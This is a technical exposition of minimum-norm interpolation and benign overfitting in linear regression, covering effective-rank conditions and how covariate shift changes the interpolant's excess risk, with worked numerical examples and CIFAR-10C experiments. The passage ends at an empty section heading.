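# Minimum-norm interpolation under distribution shift and disturbed inputs

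## Minimum-norm interpolation and benign overfitting

Linear regression predicts a number from a list of input features by multiplying each feature by a coefficient and adding up the results. When there are fewer coefficients than training examples, least squares normally singles out one best set of coefficients. When there are more, infinitely many sets fit the training data exactly, noise included, and some further rule has to choose among them. Minimum-norm interpolation takes the coefficient vector with the smallest Euclidean length. ("Interpolation" here means passing exactly through every training point.)

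A series of papers from 2019 onwards showed that minimum-norm interpolation can predict almost as well as the best possible linear rule on new data from the same source, even though it reproduces all the noise in its training labels. Researchers call this benign overfitting, because textbook statistics suggests that such a fit should predict badly. They were interested mostly because of deep learning, where networks with far more parameters than examples fit noisy labels perfectly and still predict reasonably well. Linear regression is about the simplest setting in which researchers can observe the same effect and prove why it happens.

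The proofs assume that new inputs follow the training distribution. In practice, a model often receives inputs from a different distribution or inputs that someone has disturbed, and sometimes the goal is to estimate the true coefficients rather than to predict. How well the minimum-norm interpolant performs in these cases depends on where the fitted noise ends up in its coefficients.

### One solution, three ways to reach it

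Write the n training inputs as the rows of a matrix X with p columns, where p is larger than n, and the labels as a vector y. The labels follow y = Xθ* + ε, where θ* holds the true coefficients and ε is independent noise of variance σ². As long as the rows of X are linearly independent, the minimum-norm interpolant is

θ̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y.

The matrix in front of y is the pseudo-inverse of X. Multiplying θ̂ by X gives back y, so the fit is exact. The formula shows that θ̂ is a weighted sum of the training inputs. Any other interpolant differs from θ̂ by a vector that X maps to zero, so that vector is perpendicular to every training input and therefore to θ̂. By Pythagoras, adding it makes the solution longer.

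Nobody has to ask for the shortest solution in order to get it. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, give a short proof that gradient descent on the squared error, started from zero, arrives at the same vector. Each step adds a multiple of Xᵀ(y − Xθ) to the current coefficients θ, and that is again a weighted sum of training inputs. The iterates therefore never leave the space that the training inputs span. If the step size is at most one over the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX, they converge to a least-squares solution, and only one least-squares solution lies in that space. (A start elsewhere would leave its own mark: whatever part of the starting point is perpendicular to the training inputs stays there for good.)

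Ridge regression also leads to the minimum-norm interpolator. It minimises the squared training error plus a penalty λ times the squared length of the coefficients, and its solution is Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y. As λ shrinks to zero, this becomes the pseudo-inverse formula, which is why some papers speak of "ridgeless" regression. Hastie and colleagues divide the squared training error by n, so their λ is n times smaller than the λ used here.

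### Lost signal and fitted noise

The excess risk of θ̂ is its expected squared error on a new input, minus the error that even θ* would make. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, taken to have mean zero, the excess risk equals (θ̂ − θ*)ᵀΣ(θ̂ − θ*). Substituting y = Xθ* + ε into the pseudo-inverse formula splits the error vector in two:

θ̂ − θ* = −Πθ* + Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε,

where Π projects onto the directions perpendicular to all training inputs. Averaging over the noise then gives a bias term, θ*ᵀΠΣΠθ*, and a variance term, σ² times the trace of (XXᵀ)⁻¹XΣXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹. The bias is lost signal. With n examples in p dimensions, the part of θ* outside the span of the examples leaves no trace in the data, and the shortest solution sets it to zero. The variance is fitted noise.

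The trade-off between these two terms is clearest when all features are independent and have variance 1. Hastie and colleagues let n and p grow together with p/n tending to a constant γ above 1, and find that the bias tends to ‖θ*‖²(1 − 1/γ) and the variance to σ²/(γ − 1). The variance grows without bound as γ approaches 1 and falls as features are added. At γ = 100 it is only about 1% of σ², but the bias is 99% of ‖θ*‖², so the interpolant does little better than predicting zero for every input. If ‖θ*‖² is no larger than σ², the interpolant does worse than the all-zero prediction at every γ above 1.

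*Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* (Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2019) explains both effects using aliasing, a concept from signal processing. The features are d waves of different frequencies, sampled at n evenly spaced points on an interval. At those points, each low-frequency wave coincides exactly with d/n − 1 higher-frequency waves, its aliases, so the data are equally consistent with any of them. The minimum-norm solution divides the coefficient equally among these d/n waves. Dividing a number into m equal parts cuts the sum of squares by a factor of m, so the total energy of the fitted noise falls from σ² to σ²n/d, which makes the interpolation harmless. The same division also shrinks the signal. If the true function is constant, its fitted coefficient falls from 1 to n/d, and the rest "bleeds" into the aliases.

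The solution is to give the features unequal variances. Suppose the true feature has variance w₀² and its aliases have variances w₁², w₂², and so on. The fraction of the true coefficient that survives is then w₀² / (w₀² + w₁² + w₂² + ⋯). If w₀² exceeds the sum of the aliases' variances, most of the signal stays on the true feature, while the noise can still spread out. The variances must favour the right features before any data arrive, and they do not help if the signal lies in other features.

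Muthukumar and colleagues also prove that, for Gaussian features, fitting the noise exactly adds test error of at least order σ²n/d. This bound holds for every interpolating method, even one that knows θ*. The added error can therefore vanish only if the number of features d grows faster than the number of samples n.

### Weak directions as an implicit penalty

For general inputs the natural coordinates are the eigenvectors of Σ. Let v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ … be the variances along them, and suppose that the first k are large and the many others small. Call these the strong and the weak directions, and split the columns of X accordingly into X_S and X_W. Then

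XXᵀ = X_S X_Sᵀ + X_W X_Wᵀ.

The last matrix, the Gram matrix of the weak directions, has one row and one column per training sample. Each diagonal entry is the squared length of one sample's weak part. This is a sum of many small terms, so for every sample it is close to the total weak variance c = v₍ₖ₊₁₎ + v₍ₖ₊₂₎ + …. Each off-diagonal entry is the inner product of two samples' weak parts. Its terms have random signs and largely cancel. With enough weak directions of similar size, the matrix is therefore close to c times the identity.

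With cI in its place, the strong coefficients of the minimum-norm interpolant become X_Sᵀ(X_S X_Sᵀ + cI)⁻¹y. This is the formula for ridge regression on the strong directions alone with penalty c, even though the explicit penalty λ is zero. A nonzero λ adds to c, giving a total penalty of c + λ. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) proves a version of this as a limit theorem, in which ridge regression with added pure-noise features approaches ridge regression without them at a larger penalty. The best explicit penalty can therefore be zero or even negative, a possibility that *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction* (2024) also stresses.

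The ridge-like fit on the strong directions leaves a residual, mostly noise, which the weak coefficients of θ̂ must fit exactly. The minimum-norm solution gives these coefficients a total squared length of about the squared residual divided by c, spread in tiny amounts over thousands of directions. The weak part of a new input is nearly perpendicular to the weak parts of all the training samples, so fitting the residual changes the new prediction very little.

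### Effective ranks and the conditions for benign overfitting

All this rests on the weak Gram matrix being close to a multiple of the identity, and it is fair to ask when it is. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, answer with two effective ranks, both counts of the directions beyond the k-th that allow for unequal variances:

r_k = (Σ_{i>k} vᵢ) / v₍ₖ₊₁₎ and R_k = (Σ_{i>k} vᵢ)² / Σ_{i>k} vᵢ².

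If the remaining directions all have the same variance, both ranks equal the number of those directions. The ranks get smaller as the variances become more unequal, and r_k is never larger than R_k.

The smaller rank determines where to draw the line between strong and weak. Bartlett and colleagues take k to be the first value at which r_k reaches bn, for a constant b. Past that point, they show, all eigenvalues of the weak Gram matrix lie within a constant factor of the total weak variance with overwhelming probability. (This is looser than "close to cI", but good enough for bounds up to constants.) The larger rank then gives the price of the fitted noise, which is, up to constants,

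σ² (k/n + n/R_k).

The term k/n is the error from estimating k coefficients from n samples, as in ordinary regression. The term n/R_k is the error from fitting the rest of the noise with the weak directions. Bartlett and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same form, so the noise is harmless if and only if both terms are small. If no k that is small compared with n meets the threshold, the expected excess risk is at least a constant fraction of σ², however large n is.

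Their bound on the lost signal is cruder. It requires the sum of all variances, relative to the largest, to be small compared with n. Tsigler and Bartlett (2020), in *Benign overfitting in ridge regression*, sharpen it and carry the explicit penalty along. Provided the eigenvalues of the weak Gram matrix plus λI stay within a constant factor of one another, they obtain, again up to constants,

bias: Σ_{i>k} vᵢθᵢ*² + ((λ + c)/n)² · Σ_{i≤k} θᵢ*²/vᵢ

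variance: σ² [ k/n + n Σ_{i>k} vᵢ² / (λ + c)² ].

According to these two lines, the model learns none of the signal in the weak directions, so all of that signal goes into the error. In a strong direction, the model loses less of the signal when that direction's variance is larger. The explicit penalty λ appears only in the sum λ + c, where c is the implicit penalty. As with any ridge penalty, raising λ makes the model lose more of the signal, but also fit less of the noise in the weak directions.

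So the effect of λ depends mainly on its size relative to c. When r_k is well above n, any λ between zero and c at most doubles the sum and changes the bounds by no more than a constant factor, so a small explicit penalty makes little difference. When the variances fall off quickly, say exponentially, the weak remainder provides too small an implicit penalty for any choice of k, and λ has to make up the difference. Tsigler and Bartlett set it to n·v₍ₖ₊₁₎. For independent input components, they also prove lower bounds that match the upper bounds in order of magnitude (for the bias, on average over random signs of the true coefficients), so these regimes are not just an artefact of loose upper bounds.

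### The shared example

The example used from here on has 100 training samples, 5 strong directions of variance 1 and 10,000 weak directions of variance 0.001. The noise variance is 1. The true coefficients have squared length 1 and lie entirely in the strong directions, so always predicting zero would have an excess risk of 1.

The total weak variance is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10, so the implicit penalty is about 10. The strong directions clearly end after the fifth, because r₄ is only 11, far too small for a sample size of 100, while r₅ and R₅ are both 10,000. The rate k/n + n/R_k is 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06.

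A direct calculation requires approximating the weak-direction Gram matrix by 10 times the identity and X_SᵀX_S, the corresponding matrix for the five strong directions, by 100 times the identity. With a total penalty of μ = 10 + λ, each fitted strong coefficient is then 100/(100 + μ) times its true value, plus noise of variance 100/(100 + μ)².

At λ = 0, about 91% of each true coefficient survives. The lost signal adds (10/110)² = 0.0083 to the excess risk, and the noise in the five strong coefficients adds 5 × 100/110² = 0.0413. The strong directions can fit only 5 of the 100 dimensions of the noise, which leaves a residual of squared length about 96. The weak coefficients fit this residual, and their squared length is 96/10 = 9.6. On a new input, that squared length is multiplied by 0.001, so the weak coefficients add 0.0096. The total excess risk is about 0.059.

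| Source of excess risk | λ = 0 | λ = 2.3 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal lost in the strong directions | 0.0083 | 0.0120 | 0.2744 |
| Noise fitted in the strong directions | 0.0413 | 0.0396 | 0.0113 |
| Residual fitted in the weak directions | 0.0096 | 0.0064 | 0.0001 |
| Total | 0.059 | 0.058 | 0.286 |

Ordinary least squares on only the five directions that matter, if they were known in advance, would have an excess risk of about 0.05. Fitting 100 noisy labels perfectly adds less than 0.01 to that. If all 10,005 directions had variance 1 instead, the parameter count would be the same, but the formula of Hastie and colleagues would give an excess risk of about 1.0, no better than predicting zero.

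The best explicit penalty is about 2.3, and it lowers the excess risk only to about 0.058. The improvement is small because the weak directions already supply a penalty of 10, while the ideal total penalty for the strong directions alone would be 5. Increasing the penalty further loses signal, which nearly cancels the benefit of shrinking the fit in the weak directions. An explicit penalty of 100 substantially increases the excess risk.

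These figures are approximate. For Gaussian inputs, the eigenvalues of the weak Gram matrix range from roughly 8.1 to 12.1 rather than all equalling 10, and the five strong directions also fluctuate. These deviations change the totals by a few percent, which is as much as the gap between 0.059 and 0.058, so it is safest to treat the two as equal.

### How special the benign regime is

The shared example suits interpolation unusually well, and most covariance matrices do not. Bartlett and colleagues consider a fixed distribution with infinitely many directions, where the k-th variance is k^(−α) (log(k + 1))^(−β). The excess risk of the interpolant vanishes as n grows only if α is exactly 1 and β is above 1. Even slightly faster decay leaves too few weak directions, and slower decay makes the total variance infinite. The conditions are much less restrictive in high but finite dimension. If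 the variances in p directions are the sum of a rapidly decaying sequence and a small constant, overfitting is benign provided that p grows faster than n and that the constant part, summed over all p directions, is small compared with n but not exponentially small. The shared example is of this kind.

Outside this regime, the severity of failure varies. In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Ranade and Sahai (2026) recall a classification by Mallinar and colleagues of overfitting as benign, tempered or catastrophic. The standard example of tempered overfitting is predicting by copying the label of the nearest training example, which, with plenty of noisy data, has about twice the lowest achievable error rate.

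In their own model, too large an implicit penalty can ruin interpolation even without label noise. One direction has variance 100 and carries the signal, and 50,000 others have variance 1. In an idealised training set of 500 samples, the implicit penalty of 50,000 equals the combined weight of the signal direction, 500 × 100. The interpolant therefore recovers only half of the true coefficient, and its test error is 0.2525 on a scale where predicting zero scores 1. The best predictor built from the training inputs reaches the same error with about 15 samples, but it has to overshoot the training labels to undo the shrinkage. In general, interpolation starts to work once n is well above the number of weak directions divided by the variance ratio. That threshold is about 10 samples for the shared example, which has 100.

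A comparison with tuned ridge regression can also flatter the interpolant. With equal variances and randomly oriented true coefficients, Hastie and colleagues find that the best ridge penalty is always positive and always beats interpolation. The margin may be tiny, though. Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi (2022), in *Memorize to Generalize*, show that for small noise it is about σ⁴/(γ(1 − 1/γ)³) when the true coefficients have squared length 1 on average. With twice as many features as samples and σ² = 0.01 that is 0.0004. But both methods then lose about half the signal, so nearly matching the best penalty is not the same as predicting well. (In a model with a few strong latent directions that carry the signal, Hastie and colleagues find the opposite: with many more features than samples, the best penalty goes to zero.)

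Nearly all of this theory concerns the Euclidean norm, and much of it assumes sub-Gaussian inputs, whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. Work from 2026 relaxes both restrictions. Other norms matter partly because some training algorithms favour them. In some regimes, for example, the widely used optimiser Adam picks the interpolant whose largest coefficient is smallest. *Minimum Norm Interpolation via the Local Theory of Banach Spaces* (2026) claims the first proof of benign overfitting for sub-Gaussian inputs and a norm that does not come from an inner product.

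*Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) covers the ℓp norms, which sum the p-th powers of the coefficients (p is now an exponent), for every p above 1 and sub-Gaussian inputs with independent coordinates. For p = 2 and equal weak variances, its condition reduces to requiring that the total weak variance be far below n, and n far below the number of weak directions. In the shared example, these three quantities are 10, 100 and 10,000. The upper limit on n tightens as p falls towards 1. At p = 1.5, the 10,000 weak directions count as only about 460, so the 100 samples are much closer to the limit.

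The result fails for p = 1, the norm that statisticians use to find sparse solutions. Barzilai and Shamir construct inputs that take only two values, plus and minus a constant, for which the excess risk grows like σ² log n with constant probability. Earlier papers had proved benign overfitting for the same norm with Gaussian inputs, so those proofs depended essentially on the Gaussian shape. The Gaussian case therefore should not be assumed typical at p = 1, although it appears to be typical for p above 1.

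Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum $\ell_q$-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem*, allow a wider range of input distributions. They bound the excess risk for all finite exponents above 1 under three alternative assumptions, one of which requires only mild conditions on the moments of the inputs. Outside the Euclidean case, their conditions are sufficient, but nobody has yet shown that they are necessary. They also recount a counterintuitive earlier result for Gaussian inputs of equal variance and a true signal with a single non-zero coefficient. The ℓ1 interpolant has an error that shrinks only like σ²/log n, because the ℓ1 norm is bad at dispersing noise even though it is very good at finding sparse signals. With n² features, an exponent slightly above 1 brings the error close to σ²/n.

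### What a change of test distribution does to the error

Each of these guarantees measures the error with the covariance of the training inputs. Nothing about the squared error itself requires that. Fix the fitted coefficients and draw a new input x with label xᵀθ* plus noise. The prediction misses by xᵀ(θ* − θ̂) plus that noise. Squaring, averaging over x and subtracting the noise variance leaves

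excess risk = (θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ Σ_test (θ̂ − θ*),

where Σ_test is the average of xxᵀ over the inputs on which someone judges the model. Muthukumar and colleagues go through this calculation for test inputs from the training distribution, and it goes through unchanged for any others as long as the relation between input and label stays the same. Statisticians call a change of this kind covariate shift. The training covariance determines which θ̂ comes out, and the test covariance determines how much each of its errors counts.

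If the excess risk on the training distribution is ρ, the squared coefficient error in a direction with training variance v can be as large as ρ/v but no larger. In the shared example, ρ = 0.059, so the squared error is at most 0.059 in any strong direction but could reach 59 in a weak one, even though the full vector of true coefficients has squared length 1. The actual parameter error, the squared distance between θ̂ and θ*, is about 9.6, and nearly all of it is in the weak directions.

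In general, the excess risk on the test distribution is at most the excess risk on the training distribution times the largest ratio of test variance to training variance over all directions. If no direction gains variance, the original guarantee still holds. If a weak direction's variance rises from 0.001 to 1, the ratio is 1,000 and the bound is 59, though the actual increase in risk depends on how much of the fitted noise lies in that direction.

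## Test inputs whose known directions are rescaled

The simplest test distribution shift to analyse keeps the eigenvectors of the input covariance and changes only the variances along them. Blurring a set of photographs comes close to this, because large patches of light and dark vary about as much as before while fine detail varies much less. In *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024) worked out how such rescaling affects the minimum-norm interpolant when overfitting is benign on the training distribution. Some rescalings reduce its excess risk, and the same rescaling can help or harm depending on how many low-variance directions the training inputs had.

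### One ratio per direction

The analysis assumes that the training and test covariance matrices share their eigenvectors. The inputs have variance vᵢ along the i-th eigenvector in training and tᵢ at test. The tᵢ can be any non-negative numbers in any order, so the direction with the least variance in training can have the most at test. The training inputs have mean zero, and their coordinates along the eigenvectors are independent and sub-Gaussian after scaling to variance 1. Under both distributions, each label is a linear function of the input plus independent noise.

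Mallinar and colleagues also let the true coefficients change between training and test. This mainly adds a fixed amount to the excess risk, equal to the excess risk of the old true coefficients on the new task. No amount of training data from the old distribution can reduce it, so they concentrate on the rest of the risk. From here on, the true coefficients stay the same.

When the training and test covariances share eigenvectors, the excess risk on the test distribution is the sum over directions of tᵢ(θ̂ᵢ − θᵢ*)². On the training distribution, each term has vᵢ in place of tᵢ, so the shift multiplies the contribution of direction i by tᵢ/vᵢ. Computing the test risk therefore also requires the size of each contribution on the training distribution.

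For the fitted noise, the proof takes one direction at a time out of the Gram matrix XXᵀ, as Bartlett and colleagues had done without a shift. Let zᵢ hold the n training coordinates in direction i, scaled to variance 1, and let Aᵢ be the Gram matrix of all the other directions, so that XXᵀ = Aᵢ + vᵢzᵢzᵢᵀ. The noise in coefficient i is √vᵢ zᵢᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹ε. The standard formula for the inverse of a matrix after a change of this form turns it into

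√vᵢ zᵢᵀAᵢ⁻¹ε / (1 + vᵢ zᵢᵀAᵢ⁻¹zᵢ).

Because zᵢ is independent of Aᵢ and nearly perpendicular to the few strong columns of X, Aᵢ acts on it much like c times the identity, where c is the total weak variance. The squared length of zᵢ is about n. Squaring, averaging over the noise and multiplying by tᵢ gives, roughly,

noise from direction i ≈ σ² · (tᵢ/vᵢ) · n vᵢ² / (c + n vᵢ)².

In a strong direction n vᵢ is much larger than c, and this becomes σ²(tᵢ/vᵢ)/n. In a weak direction n vᵢ is much smaller than c, and it becomes σ² n tᵢvᵢ/c². Adding up all directions gives

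variance ≈ σ² [ (1/n) Σ_{i≤k} tᵢ/vᵢ + n Σ_{i>k} tᵢvᵢ / c² ].

Mallinar and colleagues prove an upper bound of this form, up to constants, when the effective rank r_k is at least a constant times n. The probability that the bound fails shrinks exponentially in n. Under the same condition, they give a lower bound that matches it up to constants. A more general form of the lower bound holds when r_k is small, so it covers interpolants whose overfitting was not benign even before the shift.

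In the sum over weak directions, the test variance tᵢ is multiplied by the training variance vᵢ, so the ratio tᵢ/vᵢ alone can be misleading. A weak direction with a larger training variance absorbed more of the noise, so extra test variance there does more damage. If a direction hardly varied in training, its ratio may be enormous, but the damage is small because the interpolant put almost no weight on it.

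### Two factors and a reversal

The bound is easiest to read when the shift multiplies every strong variance by one factor α and every weak variance by another factor β. Then tᵢ/vᵢ = α in each of the k strong directions, and the strong sum is αk/n. In the weak directions tᵢvᵢ = βvᵢ², and since R_k = c²/Σ_{i>k} vᵢ², the weak sum is βn/R_k. In units of σ², the variance therefore goes from

k/n + n/R_k to α(k/n) + β(n/R_k),

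which is a change of (α − 1)(k/n) + (β − 1)(n/R_k).

Mallinar and colleagues call a shift beneficial if the interpolant's excess risk is lower on the test distribution than on the training distribution, and malignant if it is higher. The variance falls when at least one factor is below 1 and neither is above 1, and it rises when at least one is above 1 and neither is below 1. When one factor is above 1 and the other is below, whether the variance rises or falls depends on the relative sizes of k/n and n/R_k.

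They compare the two changes using C = |α − 1| / |1 − β|, the size of the strong change relative to the weak one. Overparameterisation is mild if n/R_k is much larger than C·k/n, and severe if it is much smaller. The severe case has more weak directions and less fitted noise. In the mild case, most of the error comes from noise that the interpolant fitted in the weak directions. Shrinking those directions at test time reduces the error by more than the extra weight on the strong directions increases it. In the severe case, the weak directions contribute almost nothing to the error, so only the change in the strong variances matters. A shift with α above 1 and β below 1 is therefore beneficial under mild overparameterisation and malignant under severe overparameterisation. The reverse holds when α is below 1 and β is above 1.

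In the shared example, k/n is 0.05 and n/R_k is 0.01. Suppose each strong variance doubles at test and each weak variance falls to a tenth of its training value. A second training distribution, used for comparison, has 1,000 weak directions of variance 0.01 instead of 10,000 of variance 0.001. The total weak variance, and so the implicit penalty, is 10 in both, but n/R_k is 0.10 in the second. The table gives the noise term for this shift and two others, with the strong part first.

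| Change at test | 10,000 weak directions of variance 0.001 | 1,000 weak directions of variance 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 + 0.01 = 0.06 | 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15 |
| Strong × 2, weak × 0.1 | 0.10 + 0.001 = 0.101 | 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 |
| Strong × 0.5, weak × 2 | 0.025 + 0.02 = 0.045 | 0.025 + 0.20 = 0.225 |
| Strong unchanged, weak × 10 | 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15 | 0.05 + 1.00 = 1.05 |

Doubling the strong variances and shrinking the weak ones raises the noise term from 0.06 to about 0.10 with 10,000 weak directions and lowers it from 0.15 to 0.11 with 1,000. The more detailed calculation, which includes the lost signal and the exact shrinkage of the strong coefficients, gives the same pattern: from 0.059 to 0.100, and from 0.146 to 0.109. (With only 1,000 weak directions the eigenvalues of the weak Gram matrix run from about 4.7 to 17.3, so treating them all as 10 is cruder than before. The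 error is probably around a tenth, which is less than the drop.)

A shift is "beneficial" if it lowers an interpolant's error relative to that same interpolant's error before the shift. The interpolant that the shift harmed still has the lower error afterward, 0.10 against 0.11. It had stored less noise whose effect the shift could reduce.

The total variance of the inputs does not reliably predict whether a shift raises or lowers the error. Mallinar and colleagues describe an earlier analysis by Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, in which n and p grow at the same rate. In that setting, a shift is malignant if it raises the total variance and beneficial if it lowers it. In the shared example, the error moves in the opposite direction to the total variance. It rises when the strong variances are doubled and the weak ones cut to a tenth, which lowers the total from 15 to 11. It falls when the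 strong variances are halved and the weak ones doubled, which raises the total to 22.5.

The change in variance is zero at the break-even point, R_k = n²/(Ck). For the shift with α = 2 and β = 0.1, C is about 1.11, so with 100 samples and 5 strong directions the break-even effective rank is 1,800. The two training distributions have effective ranks of 10,000 and 1,000, one on each side of this point. Since the break-even point grows with n², more training data can also reverse the outcome. With 300 samples instead, the noise term of the shared example would be about 0.047 without the shift and 0.036 with it, so the same shift would become beneficial.

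Which of the two regimes applies therefore depends on the shift as well as the training set. If the strong variances rise by only 10% while the weak ones fall to a tenth of their original values, C is 0.11. The shared example then counts as mildly overparameterised, at least in the sense that it is on the side of break-even where the noise term falls, though only slightly, from 0.06 to 0.056.

### The simulation

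Mallinar and colleagues checked the reversal on synthetic data with 60 training samples and 10 strong directions. The strong directions have variance 1 in training and 2 at test. The weak ones have variance 10⁻⁶ in training and 10⁻⁷ at test, so α is again 2 and β again 0.1. They varied the input dimension p and averaged each curve over 100 runs.

The curves for the training and test distributions cross twice. The shift is beneficial just above p = 60, where interpolation first becomes possible, and becomes malignant at higher dimensions, as expected. The break-even formula puts this crossing near p = 330, up to constants that the bounds leave unspecified.

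The other crossing lies below p = 60, in the range of ordinary least squares. With Gaussian inputs, every direction in this range contributes the same amount of noise on the training distribution, whatever its variance. Doubling ten of these contributions and cutting the other p − 10 to a tenth leaves the total unchanged at p ≈ 21. Between about 21 dimensions and a few hundred, the reduction in the weak directions outweighs the doubling in the other ten. This range includes the peak in error around p = n.

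The simulation tests little besides the noise terms, because the interpolant loses almost none of the signal in the strong directions. With weak variances of 10⁻⁶, even 3,000 dimensions give an implicit penalty of only 0.003, while each strong direction has a weight of 60 (its variance times the number of samples). In the shared example, where the penalty is 10 and the weight is 100, lost signal makes up about a seventh of the excess risk.

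### Blurred and noisy photographs

For real data, Mallinar and colleagues used the dogs and trucks from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. Each photograph is a list of 3,072 pixel values. They fitted the minimum-norm interpolant to either 500 or 2,000 photographs, with varying amounts of label noise, and used the sign of its output to tell dogs from trucks. The shifted test images came from CIFAR-10C, a version of the test set with corruptions at five levels of severity. They chose blur and Gaussian noise because these change the variances in opposite ways.

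Blurred images gave a lower error than unaltered ones, and noisy images a higher one. At severity 3, without label noise, the appendix lists these excess classification errors:

| Training images | Blur | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.252 | 0.313 |
| 2,000 | 0.303 | 0.467 |

The interpolant fitted to 2,000 images did barely better on noisy images than guessing between the two equally common classes, which would be wrong half the time.

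The ratios tᵢ/vᵢ explain both results. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so smooth patterns carry most of the variance and fine detail carries little. The interpolant therefore uses fine detail to fit the residual left by the strong directions. Even correct labels leave a residual, because no linear function of a few smooth patterns separates dogs from trucks perfectly. Blur averages neighbouring pixels and removes fine detail, so the ratios in those directions fall below 1 and the fitted residual has less effect on the prediction. Independent noise in each pixel adds the same variance to every direction, which hardly changes the ratio for a smooth pattern but can make the ratio for fine detail many times larger.

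The interpolant probably did better with a quarter of the data because 2,000 samples are close to the number of features, 3,072. If all the pixel directions had equal variance, the formula of Hastie and colleagues would put the fitted noise at about 1.9σ² for 2,000 images and 0.2σ² for 500. Pixel variances are very unequal, so these figures only illustrate the effect. Mallinar and colleagues correctly present the comparison as evidence that more overparameterisation improves results under both corruptions, but here they increased overparameterisation by discarding data.

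Combining the two corruptions tests the reversal better. Mallinar and colleagues applied both filters to each test image, in either order, which lowers the larger variances and raises the smaller ones. The shift still helped with 500 training images, but with 2,000 the added variance in the weak directions did harm, in one case even where the filters had added only a little noise. Both results fit the formula, since for a fixed number of strong directions, going from 2,000 images to 500 multiplies k/n by four and divides n/R_k by four. (The paper's main text at one point swaps the labels "mild" and "severe" for the two sample sizes, but the figure caption has them right.) They also tried the opposite combination by adding noise to blurred images only in the directions of high variance, and the outcome again matched the regime.

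These experiments break several of the theorem's assumptions. The corruptions do not preserve the eigenvectors exactly, and the labels do not come from a linear model. Under covariate shift the label follows the input, so adding noise to the pixels should change the label slightly, but a photograph of a dog keeps its label however noisy it is. Pixel noise is therefore partly a measurement error and not purely a change in the input distribution, though the discrepancy is small if the true coefficients lie mainly along smooth patterns. Nobody knows where the strong directions of photographs end, so Mallinar and colleagues chose k by eye, small enough to capture the main structure. The experiments support the predicted direction of each effect but do not test the formula's numerical predictions.

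### What extra weak directions protect against

Mallinar and colleagues conclude that overparameterisation makes a benignly overfitted interpolant more robust. This follows from the two-factor formula, in which the noise term vanishes as n grows if α grows more slowly than n/k and β more slowly than R_k/n. Adding weak directions raises R_k, which allows a larger β but does not change the limit on α. In the shared example, the weak variances can grow a hundredfold before the weak noise term reaches σ², compared with tenfold if there are only 1,000 weak directions. The strong variances can grow twentyfold in both cases.

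The result depends on measuring the shift as a multiple of the training variance. Suppose instead that the test distribution adds a fixed variance of 0.01 to every weak direction, as pixel noise does. In the shared example, this multiplies each weak variance by 11 and raises the weak noise term from 0.01 to 0.11. With 1,000 weak directions, it only doubles each variance, but the term still rises by 0.10, from 0.10 to 0.20. In general, adding a variance of τ² to each weak direction raises the term by about σ²nτ²/c, which depends on the total weak variance c but not on how many directions share it. Extra weak directions reduce this increase only if they also raise c, which increases the loss of signal in the strong directions.

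Having many weak directions does not reduce the error from losing the signal in them either. Each weak direction i contributes tᵢθᵢ*², where tᵢ is the full test variance in that direction.

### The bias bound and other gaps

The results for lost signal are much weaker than those for fitted noise. In a strong direction the interpolant misses a fraction c/(c + n vᵢ) of the true coefficient, so one would expect a loss of tᵢθᵢ*² · c²/(c + n vᵢ)². The lower bound of Mallinar and colleagues has this form, averaged over random signs of the true coefficients. Their upper bound, up to a constant, is

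‖θ*‖² Σᵢ tᵢ c/(c + n vᵢ),

which lacks the square on the fraction and charges every direction for the whole squared length of θ*. In the shared example without any shift it comes to about 10.4, against a direct estimate of 0.0083. Nearly all of the 10.4 comes from the weak directions, where there is no signal to lose. Always predicting zero has an excess risk of only 1, so the bound is useless here.

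Tang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models*, criticise the bound for this gap, which remains even when training and test distributions are identical. They start from the sharper bias bound of Tsigler and Bartlett and add a multiplier for the shift. When the signal lies in the strong directions and the shift has two factors, the multiplier is α + β·n/r_k. For the shared example with doubled strong variances and shrunken weak ones, the resulting bound is about 0.02, close to the direct estimate of 0.017. As in the noise term, the factor n/r_k means that more weak directions reduce the effect of β but leave the effect of α unchanged.

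Mallinar and colleagues largely ignore the bias when they classify shifts, because it was negligible in their simulations whenever the training distribution met the conditions for benign overfitting. This is reasonable for very weak tails like the one in their main simulation, but less safe when the implicit penalty is a large fraction of the strong directions' weight, because a larger α then magnifies lost signal as well as noise.

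Another restriction is that the interpolant never trains on data from the test distribution. Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, point out that a few labelled test examples are often available. Their method first fits the minimum-norm interpolant to the old data, then moves it the shortest distance that makes it fit the new examples exactly. This keeps the old coefficients only in directions perpendicular to all the new inputs, where an interpolant fitted to the new examples alone would have zeros. The old coefficients can recover signal there, but they always carry over some noise from the old data. The ratio rule applies to that noise too, so if every variance in the old data is s times its counterpart in the new data, the noise adds only 1/s as much test error as it would with equal variances. Kim and colleagues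 identify what they call "free-lunch" covariate shifts, under which the old data keep their benefit while the error from this noise falls.

How restrictive it is to assume shared eigenvectors depends on the training distribution. In the shared example, all weak directions have one variance and all five strong directions have another. Any perpendicular axes within either group are therefore eigenvectors, and with Gaussian inputs one can choose the axes to suit the test distribution. The assumption then rules out only test inputs whose strong and weak parts are correlated. When the training variances are all different, the eigenvectors are fixed, and any correlation between two of those directions in the test inputs breaks the assumption.

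## Test inputs with an arbitrary new covariance

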